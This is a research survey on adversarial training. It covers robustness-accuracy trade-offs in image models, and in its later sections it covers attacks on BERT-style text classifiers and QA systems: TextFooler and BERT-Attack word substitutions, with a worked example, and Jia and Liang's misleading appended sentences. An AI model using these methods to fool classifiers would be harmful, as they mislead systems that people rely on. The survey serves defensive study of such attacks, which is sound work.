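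Raghunathan and colleagues showed that training on altered inputs can increase the clean error even when every label is correct and a perfect, robust model exists. In their example, a linear model has true weights (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit this input. The learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 1).

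If we add an altered input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the second value has ten times the variance of the first in typical inputs, the average squared error on clean inputs rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75. With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit, and the added error would disappear.

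This shows that limited data can cause a loss of clean accuracy even when accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict. The evidence is mixed on whether limited data explains most of the loss in deep networks. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and normal training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labelled images, which suggests that it might disappear with unlimited data. But Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were more.

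The two findings are compatible if the drop in clean accuracy first grows and then shrinks as training data increases. Min and colleagues, whose work Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, proved that this happens in a simple model when the attacker is weak. When the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer, the drop persists even with unlimited data.

If missing data is the cause, unlabeled inputs might help, because they show which errors matter most on typical inputs. Robust self-training, a method from 2019, first trains a normal model and uses it to label the extra inputs. It then trains a robust model whose outputs stay close to the normal model's on those inputs. In the three-weight example, this method would select the weights that fit both training inputs and whose outputs differ least from the normal model's on typical inputs. These weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1) and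 give a clean error of 0.09, lower than with either of the other methods.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for linear models with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method never increases the clean error and makes the robust error equal to the clean error. The proof does not cover deep networks, but in later experiments, extra images reduced the loss of clean accuracy there too.

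## Reducing the clean-accuracy cost with more data, larger models and new losses

On CIFAR-10, researchers have more than halved the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training since the first PGD-trained networks, while also making models much more robust. Most of the improvement came from training on far more images.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applied robust self-training to CIFAR-10, using a normally trained network to label 500,000 extra photographs from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Gowal and colleagues trained a much larger network on such photographs in 2020. Their 2021 paper, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the photographs with 100 million images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang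 and colleagues, 2023) used a better generator.

Four later papers supply the rest of the table below. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to divide computing power between network size and data. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds an operation to the network from that study. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) switches to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the generator's internal features as well as its images. The two Gowal figures are from a leaderboard snapshot in *Auto-ART* (2026).

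| Year | Work | Main change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | PGD training on 50,000 images | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Larger network, unlabelled photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
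| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million better generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated images, larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | Operation added after training | 93.6% | 75.3% (73.1% under an adaptive attack) |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Large vision transformer, very long training | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| 2026 | Huang and colleagues | Smaller vision transformer, generator's features | 95.1% | 72.0% |

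Amini and colleagues add an operation that replaces any inner value close to its average with that average. They reason that small variations around the average carry little information about the image but give an attacker something to exploit. Within that range the operation has a gradient of zero, which probably weakened AutoAttack. Accuracy under the adaptive attack is 73.1%, slightly below the original network's 73.7%, so the gain on CIFAR-10 may not be real. The highest figure in the table from training alone is the 75.0% of Wu and colleagues. Their network trained for 10,000 epochs, five times as long as the best 2026 network.

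The drop in clean accuracy has shrunk among networks with the same architecture. A WideResNet-28-10, a common wide network, reaches 96.0% clean accuracy with normal training, according to Bunzel. The 2019 network, which had this architecture, scored 6.3 points lower. Training with 20 million generated images narrows the gap to 3.6 points, and using the generator's features as well narrows it to 2.8. Assuming all errors do equal harm and a normal network gets every attacked input wrong, the 2019 network makes fewer errors overall than the normal one once attackers alter about 10% of inputs. For the network trained with 20 million generated images, the threshold is about 5%.

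These figures probably understate the drop in clean accuracy somewhat, because the 96.0% network was trained only on the original 50,000 images. The best normally trained model on record has 99.5% clean accuracy, 3.7 points above the best robust model in the table.

### Robust overfitting and why extra images relieve it

Training a network for longer on a fixed set of images can make it less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Training usually starts with large weight updates and shrinks them at set points by cutting the learning rate. Robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut and then falls significantly, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes. The training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays about level, so the drop doesn't show up in either.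 Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, is an abrupt collapse in robust accuracy that mainly affects single-step training.

Rice and colleagues found that stopping adversarial training at peak robust accuracy matched the gains of nearly all the newer training algorithms of the time. Many of those gains may therefore have come from when training stopped.

More images help because the network trains on each one fewer times. In 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a network sees attacked versions of each training image 200 times, and a large network can learn to resist attacks on those particular images without learning much that carries over to others. Wu and colleagues used 50 million generated images and drew one real image for every four generated ones. If an epoch counts 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, then 2,000 epochs show the network 100 million images. Each real image appears about 400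 times and each generated one fewer than two times on average, so most updates use images the network has had little chance to memorise. They did not use early stopping and tested the last saved network.

They also varied the mix, training a vision transformer for 1,000 epochs each time and testing it with 40-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
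|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The network in the last row never trained on a real photograph. Transformers need a lot of data, so the gap between the first and last rows is unusually large, but convolutional networks also benefit from more data. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, a WideResNet-34-10 trained only on real images had 84.6% clean accuracy and 55.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A somewhat smaller network with a million generated images had 91.1% and 63.4%. Training twice as long on the same million images added only 0.3 and 0.6 points. With 20 million images and six times the original training length, the figures rose to 92.4% and 67.3%.

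Wang and colleagues generated training images with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and makes new ones by starting from pure noise. The model can generate images of a chosen class, so every image comes with a label. It is odd that these images help, since the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. One plausible explanation is that they fill in the space between the original images, where the classifier would otherwise have no examples. Researchers disagree about how much realism matters. Bartoldson and colleagues found that better images gave lower loss at every level of computing power. Huang and colleagues suspect that realism may not be the essential factor, because generated images are easier to classify than real ones and seem to lead networks to rely on fewer internal features.

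Extra data also changes what a developer gives up by asking for more robustness. On a ResNet-18 without extra data, raising the TRADES weight β from 1 to 5 had cost 5.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 6.0 points under PGD. Wu and colleagues varied β for a vision transformer with 50 million generated images:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 71.2% |
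| 3 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 71.0% |
| 6 | 93.1% | 70.7% |

Both figures fall above β = 3, so raising β in that range no longer improves one at the expense of the other. This fits the theory that limited data causes much of the loss in clean accuracy, although the architecture and the attack also differ between the two experiments.

### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 robustness was still low simply because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For perfect generated images, one of them is

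$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results (β is unrelated to the weight in TRADES). The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Images from a worse generator raise both B and E, and adding more of them does not lower E.

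The fitted exponents imply that, with good images, developers should increase network size and data at about the same rate. By that standard, Wang and colleagues used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large and got 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point more than Wang and colleagues. They reached the 73.7% in the table by using more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

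They project that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Matching human accuracy, which they estimate is also about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs that were among the fastest in 2024.

The projection extrapolates nearly a billion times beyond the largest run, so the exact number deserves little weight. It also assumes WideResNets and the training method of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress would require better algorithms and architectures, and some progress has followed. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer needs 44% less computation per image than Wang and colleagues' network and is 0.6 points more robust after the same number of epochs. The prediction that scaling alone brings small and shrinking gains is much better supported than the predicted date of reaching 90% or the resources needed.

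### People also misclassify some attacked images

The 90% ceiling could come from a flaw in the formula or from some attacked images no longer matching their labels. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack.

The people averaged about 64% on the attacked images, roughly 25 points below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 got 44%. If people classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the formula's ceiling.

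The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had changed the image so that most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class. The rest no longer showed a clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

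All three people were members of the research team, and images of 32 by 32 pixels are hard to read even before an attack. The 90.5% is also an upper limit, because nobody tested the other 7,371 images. Still, the result undermines the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 does not change the true label. That assumption is safer for normally trained networks, which an attacker can mislead with changes that mean nothing to a person. Once training has removed most of those weaknesses, the changes that still mislead the network more often alter what the picture shows, so some of the best networks' remaining "errors" are reasonable answers.

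### ImageNet and vision-language models

Robustness on ImageNet has also improved from almost nothing in the 2016 experiments, but at a standard perturbation budget of ε = 4/255, half that used for CIFAR-10. Even so, the 30 robust models that Bunzel compared average only 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy is on average 8.5 points lower than that of normal models with matching architectures. The ten most robust models average 77.9% clean accuracy, 13.1 points below the best normal model.

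One robust ImageNet model has 0.4 points more clean accuracy than its normally trained counterpart. This is weak evidence that a model can become robust without losing clean accuracy, because many of Bunzel's accuracy figures for normally trained ImageNet models come from the original training recipes, and newer recipes give higher accuracy.

Generated images and pretraining help here too. Huang and colleagues started from networks that had already learned general visual features from unlabelled images, then trained them adversarially on ImageNet:

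| Training (ε = 4/255) | ConvNeXt-B: clean / AutoAttack | ViT-B/16: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.9% / 49.4% | 73.8% / 51.6% |
| With 4 million generated images | 74.4% / 54.3% | 74.7% / 54.9% |
| With the generator's features as well | 76.3% / 56.4% | 76.9% / 55.5% |

Amini and colleagues report 62.1% after adding their operation to a model that had 59.6%. Given the adaptive attack's results on CIFAR-10, 59.6% is the safer figure.

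Developers want vision-language models to work on tasks they were never trained for. CLIP, the best-known example, turns an image and a set of captions into embeddings (lists of numbers) and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. Adversarial training on one set of classes can make CLIP robust on those classes but weaken its performance on other tasks. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) kept the captions in the training loss, so that an altered image still had to match its own caption better than the others. This raised accuracy under attack by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

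*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained CLIP's image encoder without labels or captions, keeping the embedding of an altered image close to the one the *original* CLIP gives the clean image. Other systems built on CLIP can therefore use the robust version without retraining. Both methods adjust an existing model. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead used adversarial examples from the start of pretraining, and reported about 20 points more robustness on ImageNet than the best earlier models. Pretraining on a very large set of images should help if limited data causes much of the problem.

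### AdvProp: adversarial examples for clean accuracy

Training on adversarial examples can even raise clean accuracy on ImageNet if robustness is not the aim, as Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) showed with their AdvProp method in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*.

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer according to their mean and spread over the current batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and spreads, so a batch containing both is normalised with a mixture that suits neither. AdvProp gives the adversarial images their own normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. After training, these extra layers are discarded and the network uses the normalisation layers for clean images.

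EfficientNet-B7, a large network at the time, gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet. It gained more on harder test sets: 6.5 points on images degraded by noise, blur and similar faults, and 7.0 points on unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify. A larger version reached 85.5% on ImageNet without extra data.

None of these results show robustness to strong attacks, because the harder test sets contain no images altered to mislead the network being tested. The deployed network also uses the normalisation layers trained only on clean images, so there is little reason to expect it to withstand PGD. AdvProp gives up robustness for accuracy, but it shows that adversarial examples can help a network classify ordinary images, as they seemed to on MNIST in 2015.

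### New losses in 2025 and 2026

Other methods change the loss or the weight update without adding data. Four recent ones are based on different explanations of the trade-off, which partly contradict one another.

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-Off*, studied losses that train a network to represent a clean image and its altered version in the same way. They found that such a loss pushes the weights in a different direction from the classification loss, and that training also suffers from the mixed-normalisation problem that AdvProp addresses. Their method, ARAT, blocks the gradient on one side of the comparison, so that the loss cannot move both representations towards each other, and adds a small network that predicts one from the other. It also splits the normalisation layers. They report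 better results than existing methods in various settings.

In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to conflict between the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses. Ordinary methods add the two gradients with fixed weights. If the weights are equal and the gradients have equal lengths but opposite directions, the sum is zero and the network stops learning. The proposed method measures the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the cosine is below a chosen value, such as 0.8, the method adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one that the cosine between the combined gradient and the clean gradient reaches 0.8. For two gradients of equal length at right angles, that means adding 1.33 times the clean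 gradient. If the cosine is above 0.8, the method uses the clean gradient alone.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, attribute the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to too much of the consistency that ARAT tries to enforce. They found that adversarial examples that still fool the network after training change its internal response less than those it resists. They think the network has learned to treat the changes to the image as noise, and so ignores information that would help it place the decision boundary correctly. Their method, RPAT, encourages the internal response to change smoothly as the image moves towards the boundary.

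*Robust Alignment* develops the same idea. The researchers selected training images so close to the decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could change the network's prediction. Weakening the attack on these images during training, or even leaving them unaltered, made almost no difference to robustness, and a suitably weaker attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images badly reduced robustness. The new method therefore uses a smaller, fixed budget for images near the boundary. It also attacks two augmented versions of each image, blends the results, and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches its predictions for the two unattacked versions, mixed in the same proportions.

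The gains reported on CIFAR-10 differ enormously:

| Method and its baseline | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-aware training, against a fixed equal weighting (ResNet-18) | 82.39% → 86.59% | 47.03% → 74.42% | PGD |
| RPAT, against ReBAT (PreActResNet-18) | 82.09% → 82.27% | 50.72% → 50.75% | AutoAttack |
| Robust Alignment, against ReBAT (PreActResNet-18) | 82.09% → 82.76% | 50.72% → 51.65% | AutoAttack |

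ReBAT is a 2023 method that averages the network's weights over the course of training.

The conflict-aware result, in which a small network without extra data matches the largest ones in the progress table, does not hold up. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024), gives the same network 35.17% under AutoAttack, whereas *Robust Alignment* reports 46.74% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training and 82.92% clean accuracy. The conflict-aware network thus seems to gain clean accuracy by losing robustness.

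The checks from the 2019 guide would have revealed a problem even without AutoAttack. When Xue and colleagues quadrupled the budget to 32/255, accuracy under PGD fell only from 74.4% to 70.3%, whereas a working attack would have reduced it much further. The earlier version also includes Square Attack, the random search, as evidence against gradient masking, but a *normally trained* ResNet-18 kept 70.3% accuracy under it, which suggests that the attack was too weak to reveal anything.

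The other two gains are small but were measured with a stronger test. RPAT improves robustness by 0.03 points, or three test images. Robust Alignment gains 0.67 points of clean accuracy and 0.93 points of robust accuracy over ReBAT, but the clean-accuracy gain disappears against another baseline in the same comparison. PGD training with simple weight averaging has 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% under AutoAttack, so Robust Alignment is 1.8 points more robust but 0.7 points less accurate on clean images. On a WideResNet-28-10, the basic version of Robust Alignment beats PGD training by 0.8 points under AutoAttack and by 0.05 points of clean accuracy, the latter well within the variation between runs.

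A million generated images improved both figures by several times as much. New losses can be combined with more data, but they tend to help less when they are. Huang and colleagues add a loss term that pulls the classifier's features towards those of the diffusion model. Without any generated images, this term raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points. With 20 million generated images, the gains on a similar network were 0.7 and 0.6 points. Another recent loss, tested in the same setting, raised robustness by 0.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points.

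## Text classifiers: perturbed word vectors and substituted words

FGSM and PGD change every pixel value slightly, and the result is still an image. Text can't be changed this way because a language model receives each word as an entry number in a fixed vocabulary, which has no entry for a word slightly closer to "bad" than "good" is.

The model's first layer turns each word into an embedding of several hundred numbers, and an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.5) and "bad" at (0.9, −0.2). If the gradient at "good" is (−0.3, −0.4), a step of length 0.1 along it leads to (0.94, 0.42). No word has that embedding, and rounding to the nearest word gives "good" again. A longer step might reach another word, but the gradient describes only small changes and may predict the loss poorly that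 far away.

There are two ways to adversarially train a text classifier. One is to train on shifted embeddings, even though they match no text. This usually improves clean accuracy but isn't designed to defend against real attackers. The other is to search for real words to substitute, which produces text an attacker could send, but the original label may no longer be correct for the altered text.

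### Perturbing the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. They first trained it to predict the next word, then to classify. For each labelled text, their method does the following:

1. Look up the embeddings of all the words and join them into one long list s.
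2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to s.
3. Shift s by a total length of ε in the direction of the gradient: r = ε g / ‖g‖₂.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on s plus the loss on s + r.

The network could learn embeddings so large that a shift of length ε would be insignificant. To prevent this, Miyato and his co-authors rescaled the embeddings to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

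They also tested virtual adversarial training, which looks for the shift that most changes the network's output and penalises that change, much as the second term of TRADES later did. This method needs no labels, so on the IMDB film review dataset it could use 50,000 unlabelled reviews as well as the 25,000 labelled ones.

| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Clean error, normal training | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
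|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 24,792 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 15,564 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (review snippets) | 9,596 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 560,000 | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% |

Adversarial training removed about 295 of roughly 1,850 errors on IMDB's 25,000 test reviews. The one setback was virtual adversarial training on Rotten Tomatoes. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the loss on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on labelled text because the labelled snippets were too few and too short.

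Learning to predict the next word gives "good" and "bad" similar embeddings, because they appear before the same nouns. "Bad" was the third-closest word to "good" in the normally trained network, but the nineteenth after adversarial training. This change makes sense, because a classifier can hardly be robust to small shifts in the embeddings if a small shift turns praise into criticism.

Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only to improve ordinary classification, not to stop an attacker. They pointed out that an attacker supplies words and presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

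### FreeLB

Later work applied the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, large networks pretrained to fill in missing words. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them briefly on labelled examples of one task. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, used multi-step PGD on the embeddings during fine-tuning. Each PGD step computes a gradient for the embeddings, and the same computation can supply a gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Ordinary PGD training doesn't use the weight gradients from the intermediate steps, but FreeLB does:

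1. Shift the embeddings by a small random amount.
2. Compute the gradients of the loss for both the embeddings and the weights.
3. Store the weight gradient. Move the embeddings a fixed distance α along their own gradient, and shorten the total shift to ε if it is longer.
4. After two or three rounds of steps 2 and 3, update the weights once, using the average of the stored gradients.

"Free" adversarial training for images updates the weights after every step, so each new perturbation is based on slightly outdated weights. FreeLB avoids this by updating them only after the last step. It also has to keep dropout fixed, switching off the same units at every step, because otherwise each step would attack a different network. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa's accuracy was 85.6% with normal fine-tuning, 87.1% with FreeLB and changing dropout, and 88.1%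 with FreeLB and fixed dropout.

Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. The smaller version of BERT's overall score rose from 78.3 to 79.4. Its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE but fell from 84.8% to 83.5% on MRPC, a paraphrase task. The large version of RoBERTa had a published score of 88.5, and an ensemble of seven FreeLB-trained networks per task reached 88.8. A more informative comparison used single RoBERTa networks on held-out data. The median score over five runs improved on all eight tasks reported, with gains ranging from 0.2 points on film-review sentiment to 3.6 points on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

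### Why clean accuracy goes up instead of down

The difference from images probably has a lot to do with how researchers choose ε. In image experiments, the threat model fixes ε, typically at 8/255, regardless of the effect on clean accuracy. Miyato and colleagues instead tuned ε on held-out clean text, and Zhu and colleagues list the best-performing ε for each task. With ε near zero, the method is almost the same as normal training, so a tuned ε should seldom give much lower clean accuracy.

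The resulting budgets are small. On IMDB, where reviews average 239 words, ε = 5 worked well, which moves each word by about 0.3 if spread evenly. Each embedding has 256 rescaled numbers, so two words picked at random from running text are typically about 23 apart. Putting the whole budget into one word would cover less than a quarter of that distance. Synonyms are closer together than random words, but this budget mostly cannot turn one word into another with a different meaning. In the two-signal task of Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy and robustness conflicted only when the budget was large enough to reverse useful signals.

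Zhu and colleagues call an attacker who can change embeddings strictly stronger than one who can only change words. This is true only if the allowed embedding changes are large enough to include the word changes. In their robustness test on RTE, 2,000 steps of PGD near correctly classified examples raised the loss by a median of 0.0005 for the normal network and 0.0003 for the one trained with FreeLB. Changes that small hardly ever alter an answer, so the test doesn't settle the matter.

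Overfitting is another part of the explanation, as it probably was with handwritten digits in 2015. Fine-tuning adjusts hundreds of millions of weights, sometimes using only a few thousand examples. However, random changes gave most of the improvement on the digits, whereas on IMDB random shifts of the embeddings reduced the error only from 7.39% to 7.20%, and adversarial shifts reduced it to 6.21%. DBpedia also improved despite its 560,000 labelled texts, so a shortage of labels can't fully explain the gains.

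Clean accuracy may also benefit because perturbed embeddings match no real text. An image network could receive an altered photograph, and resisting the change may mean ignoring detail that is useful in other photographs. Real text produces only the vectors of actual words, so a classifier can give constant answers in a small region around "good" and still treat "decent" differently. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't separate it from the effect of small budgets.

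### TextFooler, one sentence at a time

An attacker who wants real text has to choose from a huge number of word combinations. If each word of a 20-word sentence has five possible substitutes, there are about 3.7 quadrillion altered versions. Attacks therefore change one word at a time, starting with the words that most affect the classifier's prediction.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* The attack needs only the classifier's output probabilities. One example in the paper is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The word changes below come from the paper, but their order and the probabilities are invented.

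The program first deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of "negative" falls. Suppose it falls most without "contrived", then "situations", then "totally". The program does not change common function words such as "the" and "in", because doing so tends to ruin the grammar.

For "contrived", the attack takes the 50 closest words from a set of embeddings built for finding synonyms. It keeps those that are the same part of speech, then uses a separate network to discard any that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much. If none of the remaining words flips the answer, it substitutes the one that lowers the probability of the original answer most and moves on to the next word in the sentence.

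| Change | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| contrived → engineered | 78% |
| situations → circumstances | 61% |
| totally → fully | 43% |

After the third change, the classifier labels the review positive and the program stops. If several replacement words had changed the label, the program would have chosen the one that kept the sentence closest to its original meaning.

On IMDB, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, about 13 in an average review, and needed 1,134 queries per review. The attack depends on ranking the words first. On Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the ranking and 68.3% when the program changed the same share of words at random.

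*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, then uses a second copy of BERT to predict which words would fit in each position. The substitutes suit the context better than entries from a synonym list, and the attack is faster. It lowered accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% with 4.4% of the words changed and 454 queries. But a word that fits the context may change the meaning, as when "cat" replaces "dog" in "I like the dog". BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so on sentiment tasks Li and colleagues had to filter out antonyms with a dictionary.

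Both groups briefly tried training on their own adversarial examples. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on Rotten Tomatoes. Its accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1% on MNLI, a sentence-pair task, while clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.6%. The models still misclassified most attacked texts.

Many later studies use these attacks through *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a shared library with 16 attacks, plus tools for adversarial training. Researchers have since adapted the same kinds of attack to DNA.

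### A2T: training on substituted words

Yoo and Qi (2021) studied this kind of training more thoroughly in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. Their method, A2T, uses an attack fast enough to repeat during training. The attack ranks all the words with one gradient computation instead of one query per word, takes synonyms from a precomputed list, and checks sentence meaning with a smaller network. It took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

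Even at that speed, attacking each of the 20,000 reviews in their training set once would take about 33 hours. So, unlike image researchers, they did not make new adversarial examples for every batch. They trained the model normally for one epoch. Before each of three further epochs, they attacked training texts until they had adversarial examples equal to 20% of the training set, then added them to the clean texts. Using more than 20% did not make the model more robust.

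The table gives results for BERT before and after A2T training. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. PSO is an attack that uses a different search method and a different source of substitutes. SNLI is another sentence-pair task.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success of A2T's own attack | Success of TextFooler | Success of PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% → 94.5% | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 43.8% → 16.5% |
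| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.4% → 85.6% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 81.6% → 73.2% |
| Yelp | 96.3% → 96.7% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 40.3% → 26.4% |
| SNLI | 90.3% → 90.2% | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Clean accuracy barely changed. The gain on IMDB was about 130 more correctly classified test reviews out of 25,000. On Rotten Tomatoes it was two out of 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

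As Yoo and Qi emphasise, A2T lowered the success of unfamiliar attacks in nearly all cases, but often by very little. TextFooler still succeeded against more than nine in ten texts on Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI, and slightly more often than before on Yelp. A2T's own attack works under strict limits on changes to meaning, which is why it fooled the normally trained model less than half the time on three of the four datasets. Training against it seems to protect well against attacks within those limits and much less against others.

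The IMDB results also show why the attack has to be rerun against the adversarially trained model. In Yoo and Qi's test, the A2T model correctly classified 94% of 1,000 TextFooler examples that had misled the normal model, but a new TextFooler attack on the A2T model still succeeded 66% of the time.

### Learning to ignore the last sentence

An earlier experiment had shown that such protection can be narrow. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested systems that answer questions about a paragraph by picking out a phrase. They added a misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the original text unchanged. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer as John Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered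 "Jeff Dean". Across 16 systems, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

They then trained one system on the original paragraphs together with copies that had a misleading sentence added:

| Test paragraphs | Normal training (F1) | Training with added sentences (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Misleading sentence at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
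| Misleading sentence at the start, with new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The third row suggests that the system had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen, such as "Jeff Dean". The first two rows don't show this failure, and on their own they would make the training look like a near-complete success with a loss of 0.7 points. Image networks trained with FGSM fail in much the same way.

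*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training them with PGD on embeddings, or against gradient-guided word swaps of the kind also used on chat models, did not reliably help when the attacker inserted extra content. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent protection.

### Do the substitutions keep the meaning?

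All these success rates assume that the original label is still correct for the altered text. In one of BERT-Attack's published examples, the classifier must label how "Some rooms have balconies" relates to the claim that all the rooms have balconies. The correct label is "contradiction", but when the attack changes "Some" to "Many", BERT predicts "neutral". Li and colleagues count this as an error, but "neutral" is a reasonable answer because a hotel where many rooms have balconies may have one in every room.

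The attacks' developers checked their examples with people on a small scale. Jin and colleagues had two judges label 100 sentences per task, and the labels for original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on SNLI. For BERT-Attack, human accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB and from 90% to 70% on MNLI. A good part of the attack's apparent success on MNLI therefore came from texts that people also misjudged.

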